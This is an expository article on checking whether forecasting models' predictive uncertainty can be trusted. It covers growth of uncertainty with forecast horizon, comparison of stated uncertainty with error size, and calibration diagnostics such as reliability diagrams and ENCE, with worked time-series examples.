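# Testing whether a model's predictive uncertainty can be trusted: growth with forecast horizon, agreement with error size, and calibration

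## What a predictive standard deviation claims, and three ways to check it

Predictive uncertainty describes how far the outcome may fall from the predicted value. A weather model might predict a high of 20 degrees for tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Many decisions depend on the standard deviation as much as on the predicted value. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions health authorities that plan hospital capacity from forecasts of case numbers, and grid operators that must balance supply against demand. Both hold too little in reserve if the stated uncertainty is too small, and pay for reserves that nobody uses if it is too large.

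Meteorologists developed many of the methods for checking predictive standard deviations, and economists, chemists, physicists and machine-learning researchers now use them too. Three common checks are whether the stated uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, whether it is larger where the errors are larger, and whether stated confidence matches observed accuracy. Probability theory supports these checks to different degrees, and a model can pass one and fail another.

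### What the number means

A point forecast is a single value. A probabilistic model gives a predictive distribution, the full set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values of the outcome. Intervals and quantiles are summaries of that distribution (a quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes should fall). So is the predictive standard deviation, which measures the distribution's spread. If the outcome is $y$, and the predictive distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the claim is

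$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2\right] = \sigma^2 .$$

Over many similar cases, the squared error should average $\sigma^2$. The standard deviation is therefore the model's estimate of its typical error size, and larger errors will sometimes occur even if its predictive distribution is exactly right.

Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, takes a predictive standard deviation to claim only that the error is a random draw from a distribution centred on zero with that standard deviation. This leaves the shape of the distribution open, so a standard deviation alone does not determine an interval. The share of errors within one standard deviation of zero is 68% for a normal distribution (the bell curve), 58% for a flat one, and 76% for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution. Reading "20 plus or minus 2" as a 68% interval therefore requires an assumption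 about shape.

Now suppose the temperature reaches 25 degrees. The error is 2.5 standard deviations, and under a normal distribution errors at least that large occur about once in 80 cases. Either the model understated its uncertainty or this was the one day in 80. Small errors are even less informative. An error of 1 degree is less than twice as likely under a standard deviation of 1 as under a standard deviation of 3. A single outcome can prove a predictive distribution wrong only if the distribution ruled it out, and a normal distribution doesn't rule out any value.

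Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, built their account of forecast evaluation around this difficulty. In their framework, the forecaster issues a predictive distribution on each occasion, and the outcome is one draw from a true distribution. Nobody observes the true distribution, so any judgement has to rest on pairs of forecasts and outcomes, pooled across cases. If the errors are normal and all share one true standard deviation, 50 cases are enough to estimate it to within roughly 10%, and 5,000 to within roughly 1%. But real cases seldom share one standard deviation, and the choice of which cases to pool determines which faults a check can detect.

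### How models produce it

Some neural networks have two outputs, a mean and a variance. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such networks to minimise

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

averaged over the training cases. A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the second term and raises the first, and the sum is lowest where $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. Training thus pushes the stated standard deviation towards the typical error, at least on the training data.

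An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model, and the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks with different random starting points as a default. Dropout at prediction time produces a similar spread from one network by running the same input through it many times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. Some other models output a set of quantiles directly, such as the values below which 10%, 50% and 90% of outcomes should fall. Others generate many possible future paths, and the values of those paths at each time step give the predictive distribution for that step.

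All of these methods are in current use. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) groups general-purpose forecasting models, pretrained on large collections of time series, by the form of their output. Among the recent models it lists, the largest group outputs quantiles directly. These models do not output a standard deviation, so users have to estimate one from the quantiles and assume something about the distribution beyond the outermost ones.

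Whatever the method, two different things can contribute to the spread. One is noise in the data, which would remain even if the model were perfect. The other is the model's own ignorance, which more data or a better model would reduce. Specialists call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, split the predictive variance accordingly. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, about which the training data leave some doubt,

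$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\right]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\right)}_{\text{ignorance}} .$$

For an ensemble whose members each output a mean and a variance, the first term is the average of the members' variances and the second is the variance of their means. The boundary between the two depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is predictable in principle if the model tracks the die's motion and is otherwise noise.

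Leaving out a term can make the uncertainty estimate much worse. A common shortcut is to train several networks to predict only a mean and use the scatter of their predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise of standard deviation 3, and got worse uncertainty estimates than from networks that also learned a variance. The scatter leaves out the noise. With unlimited data it would shrink towards zero, but outcomes would still typically differ from the curve by about 3. Observed errors combine noise with error in the predicted mean, so comparing predictions with outcomes tests only the total uncertainty.

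### The vocabulary of checking

The usual summary of observed errors is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For $n$ cases with predictions $\mu_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\mu_i)^2}.$$

The root-mean-square error is the natural counterpart of the predictive standard deviation, which is the square root of an expected squared error. Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1.

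Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's stated intervals. If the intervals are meant to contain 90% of outcomes, coverage should be close to 90%. Each outcome counts as either inside or outside its interval, and the result applies only to the interval level tested. Haußmann and colleagues note that a model can have correct coverage even when its assumptions are false.

Calibration, more broadly, is the agreement between stated probabilities or standard deviations and what happens over many cases. A model that states too little uncertainty is overconfident, and one that states too much is underconfident. Sundial, a forecasting model evaluated in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, was very overconfident, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression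 Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes how overconfidence can arise. A network that fits its training data closely has small errors on that data, so training reduces the stated standard deviations to match. Errors on new data are larger, but the stated standard deviations remain small.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes. This is why forecasters also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the difference by simulating 10,000 occasions. On each one, the outcome came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean was itself drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. An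 ideal forecaster knew the mean and stated a standard deviation of 1. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run record, so always predicted zero with a standard deviation of 1.41. Both forecasters' intervals have correct coverage at every level, but the ideal forecaster's are almost a third narrower. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Much turns on whether calibration holds on average or conditionally. Average calibration covers all cases pooled together, so that overconfidence in some can cancel underconfidence in others. Conditional calibration has to hold within groups of cases, which an analyst may form by predicted value, by forecast horizon (how many time steps ahead the forecast reaches) or by the stated uncertainty itself. Levi and colleagues make the last of these their definition:

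$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2 \mid \sigma\right] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every stated } \sigma .$$

Cases with a predictive standard deviation of 2 should have an RMSE of 2, and cases with a predictive standard deviation of 5 should have an RMSE of 5. Pernot proposes the word "tightness" for calibration that holds at each level of predicted uncertainty, and warns that calibration over a whole data set does not guarantee it.

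### The three expectations

Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression*, state the three common checks as expectations. The first is that "a wider prediction horizon should result in higher uncertainty". The second is that "larger errors (for instance, mean squared error) should yield higher uncertainty". The third, calibration, is that the standard deviation "should be proportional to the accuracy of the model". They compared six ways of obtaining uncertainties from neural networks on hourly records of air pollution and air pressure, and no model they tried met every expectation.

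The expectation that uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon is still common, and it rests on the idea that the far future is harder to predict than the near future. *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators* (2025), which reports forecasts of unemployment up to four steps ahead, calls the widening of its 90% intervals "a desirable property". Whether a correct forecast has to widen depends on how the quantity being forecast behaves over time. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro also expected calibration error to stay roughly constant as the horizon lengthened, because uncertainty and error should rise together. On that view, growth in uncertainty is a sign of quality only if it matches the growth in error.

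A model outputs its standard deviation before anyone knows the error, so saying that larger errors "yield" larger standard deviations reverses the order of events. Cases with larger predicted standard deviations should have larger errors on average. Individual cases will often break this pattern, since a small error is quite likely even when the standard deviation is large.

A larger standard deviation should go with lower accuracy, so "proportional to the accuracy" is backwards if read literally. The abstract of the same paper says that "the model's confidence should be proportional to its accuracy", which gets the direction right because confidence falls as the standard deviation rises. Proportionality is also too weak a requirement, because a standard deviation that is always half the typical error is perfectly proportional to it but wrong by a factor of two. The defensible requirement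 is that the standard deviation equal the typical error, as in the definition by Levi and colleagues, and that intervals contain the share of outcomes they are supposed to contain. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro caution that there are "no strict guarantees that uncertainty is proportional to error", since every method they tested only approximates its target distribution.

### Four forecasters

We can compare the checks using an invented example. Half of all days are calm and half are rough. Each day, four forecasters issue the same temperature forecast, which is right on average. Its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on rough ones. The forecasters differ only in the standard deviation they attach to it.

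| Forecaster | Stated on calm days | Stated on rough days | Average stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 or 3, by coin toss | 1 or 3, by coin toss | 2 |

A's figure is the square root of the average of $1^2$ and $3^2$. This equals the RMSE over all days, which is the same for all four because their forecasts are the same. B can tell calm days from rough ones but always states half the true value. C is correct every day. D uses the same two numbers as C, equally often, but regardless of the weather. C and D are therefore equally sharp, and only comparing them with outcomes can tell them apart. Gneiting and colleagues, who invented forecasters for the same purpose, called theirs caricatures but said such faults are frequent in practice.

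### What each kind of evidence can show

In an example like this one, we define the true distribution ourselves, so we can prove which checks C must pass and which faults a given check will miss. These proofs don't establish whether any actual model resembles C, which mathematics alone cannot determine.

Simulations offer the same advantage for trained models. Levi and colleagues generated 50,000 cases in which they had set the standard deviation of every outcome, and could then see whether random numbers would pass a check when used as predicted standard deviations. Such experiments are good for exposing faulty tests, but their data are usually much simpler than real forecasting data.

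The true standard deviations are unknown for held-out data (real cases kept out of training), so stated and observed error can only be compared over groups of cases. A clear mismatch is evidence against the model, while a match supports it for the groups examined, under conditions like those in the test data. Haußmann and colleagues point out that most methods are calibrated only for new cases from the same source as the old ones, and that whether stated uncertainty rises when conditions change depends on the method.

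Operational records are forecasts that weather services, river authorities and central banks issued before the outcome was known. They come closest to showing whether the stated uncertainty was reliable when people used it, including during changes that no test set contained. But the extreme events that matter most are rare and can't be rerun, and agencies revise their models over time, so a long record may cover several different systems.

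## When uncertainty should grow with the forecast horizon, and when it should not

A longer horizon leaves more time for surprises. Whether that makes the outcome harder to predict depends on how long the effects of each surprise last. Two standard time series models differ only in how long these effects last, and we can calculate the correct predictive standard deviation exactly for both.

### A random walk and an autoregression

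In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random shock, $y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. Suppose the shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The best forecast at every horizon is then the current value, and the error after $h$ steps is the sum of $h$ shocks. Variances of independent shocks add, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+h}\mid y_t) = h\,s^2 .$$

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon. At step 100 it is ten times its one-step value, and it has no upper limit.

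In a first-order autoregression, only a fraction $\phi$ of each value carries over to the next step, so $y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. Substituting this equation into itself $h-1$ times gives

$$y_{t+h} = \phi^h y_t + \varepsilon_{t+h} + \phi\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1} + \dots + \phi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The forecaster knows $\phi^h y_t$, and everything after it is error. Older shocks have had longer to fade, so they contribute less:

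$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+h}\mid y_t) = s^2\left(1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}\right) = s^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}.$$

Lee (2025), in *Nonlinear Forecast Error Variance Decompositions with Hermite Polynomials*, sets out the same sum for systems of several linked variables. With $s = 1$, the correct standard deviations are:

| Process | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
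| Random walk | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 | none |
| Autoregression, $\phi = 0.9$ | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| Autoregression, $\phi = 0.5$ | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Independent values, $\phi = 0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ceiling is the standard deviation of the series, which is the uncertainty a forecaster would state knowing only the long-run record. With $\phi = 0.9$, the uncertainty has risen most of the way to this ceiling by step ten. With $\phi = 0.5$, it has almost stopped growing by step two, so a nearly flat curve can be correct.

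Average errors in weather forecasts also grow fastest at the start and then level off, according to *Forecast Error Growth*, part of a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The level depends on whether the forecast is a single model run or the mean of the predictive distribution. The squared error of a single run eventually averages twice the long-run variance of the weather, as Buizza and Leutbecher noted in *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015), because by then the run and the outcome are like two weather states picked at random. The squared error of the mean levels off at half that, which is the long-run variance itself. A predictive standard deviation should therefore be close to the errors of the mean, and comparing it with the errors of a single run would make a correct model look overconfident.

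Uncertainty can also stay nearly flat at short horizons before it grows. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, modelled forecasts of Germany's economic growth in a calendar year. The RMSE in their model is almost constant over the last ten weeks of the year, much higher at longer horizons, and almost constant again beyond about 80 weeks.

### Why the average error of optimal forecasts never falls

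Patton and Timmermann (2011) show in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* that the expected squared error of optimal forecasts never falls as the horizon lengthens, provided the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations do not change over time. The optimal forecast here is the one with the smallest expected squared error, which is the mean of the outcome given everything the forecaster knows at the time.

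On Wednesday, a forecaster still knows everything she knew on Monday, so she could reissue Monday's forecast for Friday. If her new forecast were worse on average, it wouldn't be optimal.

For a formal proof, fix the outcome $y$, and let $I_L$ be the information available at the long horizon (Monday) and $I_S$ the information available at the short horizon (Wednesday). $I_S$ contains all of $I_L$. The law of total variance then gives

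$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid I_L) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid I_S)\mid I_L\right]}_{\text{uncertainty that will remain}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y\mid I_S]\mid I_L\right)}_{\text{variance of the forecast revision}} .$$

For an optimal forecast, the conditional variance averaged over all occasions equals the mean squared error. Averaging therefore turns the left side into the mean squared error at the long horizon, and the remaining uncertainty into the mean squared error at the short one. The variance of the revision cannot be negative, so the long-horizon error is at least as large as the short-horizon error. The two are equal only if nothing learned between Monday and Wednesday changes the forecast.

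The argument so far is about two forecasts of the same Friday, but a plot of uncertainty against horizon usually compares Tuesday with Friday in a forecast issued on Monday. Applying the argument to such a plot requires stationarity, under which four-day forecasts have the same expected squared error whichever day they are for.

The ceiling follows from the same argument. The error of an optimal forecast is uncorrelated with the forecast, so the variance of the series is the variance of the forecasts plus the mean squared error. In the autoregression with $\phi = 0.9$, the ten-step forecasts have a variance of 0.64 and their errors a variance of 4.62, which add up to the series' variance of 5.26. As the errors grow with the horizon, the forecasts have to vary less. An analyst can check whether they do without waiting for outcomes, but Patton and Timmermann warn that this tests only whether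 the forecasts are consistent with each other. Optimal forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the real one would pass.

The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't constrain any single forecast. It also assumes that the forecasts are optimal. An example from Patton and Timmermann shows that the error of suboptimal forecasts can fall as the horizon grows. Each value in the series is 0.1 times the previous value plus 0.8 times the value before that, plus a shock. If a forecaster uses only the latest value and fits a separate equation for each horizon, her mean squared error is 0.75 times the variance of the series at one step and 0.28 times at two. If she instead applies the one-step equation twice, the two-step figure is 0.64. An optimal forecaster would use the last two values and get about 0.27 at both steps.

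The forecaster with separate equations could still state her uncertainty correctly by giving her typical errors, which are 0.87 standard deviations of the series at one step and 0.53 at two. The fall in uncertainty shows that her one-step forecast wastes information. Raising the two-step figure to remove the fall would only make her underconfident at two steps.

Forecasts from fitted models are never quite optimal, because the parameters are estimates. Patton and Timmermann ignore this estimation error, and note that their results may not hold in finite samples where it matters. Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2011), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, measured its effect on a related Patton-Timmermann test of whether forecast revisions are predictable. They fitted the correct type of model to 1,000 simulated observations, and the test rejected its forecasts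 11.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When they recomputed the critical values from simulations that included the estimation step, the rejection rate was 4.6%.

### When a correct forecast becomes less uncertain

A formula that Lee quotes helps explain why single forecasts can break the pattern. The variance of an outcome $h$ steps ahead is the sum of the variances of the $h$ forecast revisions still to come. Moving to step $h+1$ adds a revision, but it also changes the target, which changes all the other revisions. In the autoregression above, the new sum contains all the old terms plus one more, so the uncertainty has to grow. The uncertainty at each horizon also doesn't depend on the recent behavior of the series, which Lee considers unrealistic for economic data. In models where it does, every term can shrink, so uncertainty can fall as the horizon grows.

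Financial volatility is the standard case. Daily returns are hard to predict in direction, but large movements tend to follow large movements. Suppose that the variance of tomorrow's return is $v_1$, that the long-run variance is $\bar v$, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the gap between them persists each day. Then

$$v_h = \bar v + \rho^{\,h-1}(v_1-\bar v).$$

If the variance is 4 now, the long-run value is 1 and the persistence is 0.9, the correct standard deviation falls from 2 at step one to about 1.5 at step ten. On a calm day, the standard deviation would start below 1 and rise. The squared error averages 1 at every horizon over calm and turbulent days together, which is consistent with the theorem.

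Whether uncertainty should grow also depends on the quantity being forecast. The share price ten days from now reflects all ten daily returns, so if we treat the price change as their sum, their variances add up. During the same turbulent spell, the standard deviation of the price rises from 2 to about 5.4, while that of the daily return falls.

Uncertainty also shrinks when a system settles after a disturbance. For example, someone might guess the current temperature of a cup of coffee with an error whose standard deviation is 5 degrees. If the coffee's excess over a known room temperature shrinks by a fifth every ten minutes, so does the error, and after 100 minutes its standard deviation is about half a degree. Random shocks slow this decline but don't necessarily reverse it. In the earlier autoregression with $\phi = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, if a disturbance leaves the current value uncertain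 with a standard deviation of 4, the correct standard deviation for the forecast is 3.74 at step one and 2.56 at step ten, and it keeps falling toward the usual limit of 2.29.

Some targets are noisier at certain hours. If road traffic varies more at 5 p.m. than at 3 a.m., a forecast issued at 4 p.m. may need a larger standard deviation one hour ahead than eleven hours ahead. Averaging over many days doesn't remove this pattern if every forecast starts at 4 p.m.

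Patton and Timmermann mention a similar case in economics. US growth became much less volatile around 1984, so a forecast made in 1982 could well have had a larger expected error for 1983 than for 1985. But a forecaster in 1982 who couldn't have foreseen the change had no reason to state less uncertainty for 1985, even though the errors turned out smaller. To handle such cases, Patton and Timmermann hold the target date fixed and compare forecasts issued at different times before it, so that the theorem holds even if the series isn't stationary.

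### Comparing stated growth with observed growth

Since the correct curve can rise, stay flat or fall, it is more useful to compare the stated uncertainty with the errors. For each horizon, the analyst divides the square root of the average stated variance by the RMSE. The variances are averaged first because averaging the standard deviations gives too low a figure when the stated uncertainty differs between cases. Forecaster C in the earlier example stated the right uncertainty every day, yet her average stated standard deviation was 2 and her RMSE was 2.24.

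The table below applies this to three invented models of the autoregression with $\phi = 0.9$. All three make optimal point forecasts. For the standard deviation, one uses that of a random walk, one always uses 1, and one uses half the correct value.

| Step | RMSE | Ratio, random-walk growth | Ratio, always 1 | Ratio, half the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
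| 2 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.21 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Checking only whether uncertainty grows would reject the model that always states 1 and accept the other two. But the random-walk model states almost twice the correct uncertainty at step 20, and the third model states half the correct value, even though its uncertainty grows at exactly the right rate. The ratio of stated to correct uncertainty has to be close to one at every horizon.

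Forecast errors are best compared across horizons using the same target dates. Otherwise a stormy week may count towards the one-day errors but not the ten-day errors, and the comparison will partly reflect that week's weather.

Multi-step errors also overlap. Ten-day forecasts issued on successive days have nine days in common, so in a random walk their errors share nine of ten shocks and have a correlation of 0.9. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, show for a broad class of autoregressive processes that the errors of optimal $h$-step forecasts can be correlated up to $h-1$ steps apart. A year of daily forecasts therefore provides much less evidence than 365 independent cases would. For a random walk with normal shocks, 365 ten-day errors determine the RMSE about as precisely as 54 independent errors would. The standard error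 is roughly 10%, but the usual formula for independent cases gives 4%.

Block resampling takes the overlap into account. The analyst cuts the record into blocks of consecutive dates, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the old one, and recalculates the ratios. Repeating this many times shows how much the ratios vary by chance. Drawing single dates would destroy the correlation between neighbouring errors and make the results look too precise. The analyst should also keep each date's forecasts for all horizons together, because a surprise on one day affects several of them. Blocks shorter than the horizon still break up much of the overlap, so longer horizons need longer blocks. A short record may contain too few of these for the method to be of much use.

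### The horizon monotonicity test

Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, turn the theorem into a formal test for quantile forecasts. They score each forecast with the "tick" loss. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss is $\tau(y - q)$ when the outcome is above the forecast and $(1-\tau)(q - y)$ when it is below. For a 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 if the outcome is one unit above the forecast and 0.1 if it is one unit below. The true quantile has the lowest expected loss, and by the same nested-information argument as before, the expected loss of optimal forecasts of a stationary series cannot fall as the horizon grows.

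The test compares every pair of horizons at every quantile level. With ten horizons and three levels, that makes 135 comparisons. For each comparison $j$, let $\bar d_j$ be the average loss at the longer horizon minus the average loss at the shorter one, over $P$ target dates, and let $\hat\sigma_j$ be an estimate of the variability of that difference which allows for correlation over time. The test statistic is

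$$U = \sum_j \left(\min\left\{0,\ \frac{\sqrt{P}\,\bar d_j}{\hat\sigma_j}\right\}\right)^2 .$$

Only negative differences count, meaning cases where the longer-range forecasts did better. A large positive difference in one comparison cannot offset a violation elsewhere.

Some negative differences will arise by chance, so Fosten and colleagues use block resampling to estimate how large $U$ can get without a real violation. They subtract the original $\bar d_j$ from each resampled one, which centres the differences on zero. They also drop comparisons where the longer-range loss was clearly larger in the original data, because those are unlikely to contribute violations and would make the test too cautious. The test rejects optimality if $U$ exceeds the 95th percentile of the resampled values. In large samples, and under their assumptions, it wrongly rejects optimal forecasts at most 5% of the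 time.

A rejection means that some forecasts were systematically more accurate at longer horizons than at shorter ones, as in the example with 0.75 and 0.28. Fosten and colleagues suggest that this can happen when forecasters use different models at different horizons or leave a relevant variable out of the short-range models.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because badly overconfident long-range quantiles raise a model's long-range loss, which makes the test easier to pass. Patton and Timmermann found a similar weakness when they simulated the equivalent test on squared errors. They added noise to optimal forecasts of a series that resembled US inflation, with more noise at longer horizons, and with 100 observations the test had almost no ability to detect it. The test can catch a short-range forecast that wastes information, but it cannot replace comparing stated uncertainty with RMSE.

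### Separate outputs and fed-back forecasts

How a model's uncertainty changes with the horizon depends partly on how it forecasts several steps ahead. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) describes the main strategies. A direct strategy trains a separate model for each horizon. A multi-step strategy trains one network to output the forecasts for all horizons at once. A recursive strategy trains a model to predict one step ahead and then applies it repeatedly, using each prediction as an input for the next.

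Direct and multi-step networks usually have a separate output for the standard deviation at each horizon. Training pushes each output towards the typical error at its own horizon, and nothing in the usual loss requires the standard deviation at step 20 to be at least as large as at step 19. In the autoregression with $\phi = 0.9$, the correct increase between those two steps is less than 0.2%, so even a small estimation error can reverse the order. A dip of that size is harmless, but a larger one could be a fault or reflect one of the exceptions above, and the only way to tell is to check the forecast errors at those horizons.

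A designer can force a model's uncertainty to grow with the forecast horizon. In one of their models, Krüger and Plett made the standard deviation an S-shaped function of the horizon, which always rises and then levels off. This was reasonable because their 1,307 German forecast errors were spread over 525 horizons, or about two and a half errors each. The same constraint would be wrong for daily returns after a market crash.

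Recursive models have a different problem. Suppose the one-step model is a correct autoregression with $\phi = 0.9$ and $s = 1$. To forecast two steps ahead, the program needs tomorrow's value, doesn't have it, and uses the point forecast $\phi y_t$ in its place. The model then outputs a standard deviation of 1, as it would if tomorrow's value were known. By the law of total variance, the correct figure is

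$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+2}\mid y_t) = \underbrace{s^2}_{\text{shock at step two}} + \underbrace{\phi^2 s^2}_{\text{doubt about step one}} = 1.81,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.35. Feeding back the point forecast discards the doubt about step one. At step ten the model still states 1, although the typical error is 2.15. This is the "always 1" model in the table above.

When volatility changes over time, feeding point forecasts back into a model as data can make its predicted uncertainty fall too far. Hoogerheide and colleagues simulated returns whose variance each day is 0.5 plus half the square of the previous day's return. After a return of 3, the correct variance is 5 for the next day and 3 for the day after. But the point forecast of the next day's return is zero, and if the program feeds that zero back as data, the model gives a variance of 0.5 for the second day instead of 3.

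Models that generate many future paths avoid the problem. For each path, the program draws a random value from the predictive distribution for step one, feeds it back, draws a value for step two, and continues to the end of the horizon. Because the paths differ at step one, the uncertainty about that step carries into later steps. This also works for nonlinear models, where, as Lee notes, exact formulas quickly become unmanageable.

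Any mistake in the one-step model still carries over to the paths. If the true $\phi$ is 0.95 and the fitted value is 0.9, the one-step RMSE is only about 1% larger than the model implies, too small a difference to detect in most data sets. But the true standard deviation levels off at 3.20, so the model's long-horizon value of 2.29 is 28% too small. Drawing a different plausible value of $\phi$ for each path would account for some of the uncertainty about $\phi$. Chatfield (1998) warned in *Prediction Intervals* that intervals tend to be too narrow in general.

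## Comparing stated uncertainty with the size of the errors

Average stated uncertainty can match the RMSE at every horizon even when overconfidence in some cases cancels underconfidence in others. Levi and colleagues' definition of calibration rules this out by requiring the squared error to average $v$ among cases with a stated variance of $v$. Most models rarely output the same variance twice, so analysts group cases with similar values. The groups have to be fairly large because, as *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) points out, errors vary widely at any given level of uncertainty even if the forecasts are perfectly reliable. For example, if errors are normal and the stated standard deviation of 2 is correct, one error in ten has a magnitude below 0.25 and one in ten has a magnitude above 3.3.

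### Building the error-versus-uncertainty plot

The plot takes four steps:

1. Sort the held-out cases by stated standard deviation.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups, or bins, with equal numbers of cases.
3. For each bin, compute the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average stated variance, and the RMSE.
4. Plot each bin as a point, with its RMV on the horizontal axis and its RMSE on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.

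For a bin $B_j$ that contains $k$ cases, the root mean variance is

$$\mathrm{RMV}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in B_j}\sigma_i^2},$$

and $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$ is the RMSE of the same cases.

Levi and colleagues call the plot a reliability diagram, a name also used for an older plot of observed frequency against stated probability. Weather forecasters have compared stated uncertainty with error size in the same way since at least 1997. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* applies the comparison to ensembles from four weather centres, using 20 bins of equal size.

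Using fewer, wider bins reduces noise but mixes cases with quite different stated uncertainties, so faults can cancel within a bin. If the errors in a bin of $k$ cases are independent and normal, the standard error of its RMSE is about $1/\sqrt{2k}$ of the true value, or 5% with 200 cases. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, recommends estimating this scatter by resampling, because without error bars a reader can't tell whether a departure from the diagonal is real or due to chance. Forecasts that overlap in time need block resampling here too.

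### Reading its shape

Points above the diagonal mean that errors were larger than the stated uncertainty, so the model was overconfident. Points below it mean that the model was underconfident. Some authors may swap the axes, which reverses this reading.

If the points lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope other than 1, the model distinguishes easy cases from hard ones, and only the scale of its uncertainty is wrong. If the slope is 2, for example, doubling every stated standard deviation would put all the points on the diagonal.

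A flat line means the typical error was the same whatever the stated uncertainty. A flat line is easy to overlook if the stated uncertainties hardly vary. In one simulation, Pernot replaced correct uncertainties with random values that differed from a constant by about 10%. The points were noticeably off the diagonal only in the two outermost bins, because the others lay close to where the flat line crosses the diagonal.

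A line that rises too slowly and crosses the diagonal means the stated uncertainties vary more than the typical errors do. Leutbecher describes this pattern in ECMWF ensemble forecasts one to two days ahead, where large spreads exceeded the typical error and small spreads fell below it. By day five, the relationship was close to ideal. Small ensembles can produce the same pattern by chance. The spread of five members typically differs by about a third from the spread of the distribution they come from, so the bin with the highest spread contains many cases where the members happened to land far apart. If the true uncertainty never changed, the plot for a five-member ensemble would be flat even if every member were drawn from the correct distribution.

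The points may also follow the diagonal for most of its length but depart from it at one end. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, examined a model's predictions of the energy needed to split molecules into atoms. The errors matched the stated uncertainty when it was below about 0.02 electronvolts, but were larger than the stated uncertainty when it was higher. Only 980 of the 13,885 molecules were in this upper range, and Pernot suggests that the mismatch may be due to the sparse data.

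The four invented forecasters from the first section each produce a different plot. Forecaster A always states 2.24, so her plot is a single point on the diagonal. B's points lie at twice her stated values, and C's lie on the diagonal. D's form a flat line at 2.24 because calm and rough weather are equally common whether he states 1 or 3.

### One number for the plot, and a second for what it misses

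Levi and colleagues summarise the plot with the expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE. It is the average relative gap between stated and observed error over the $N$ bins:

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j-\mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j} .$$

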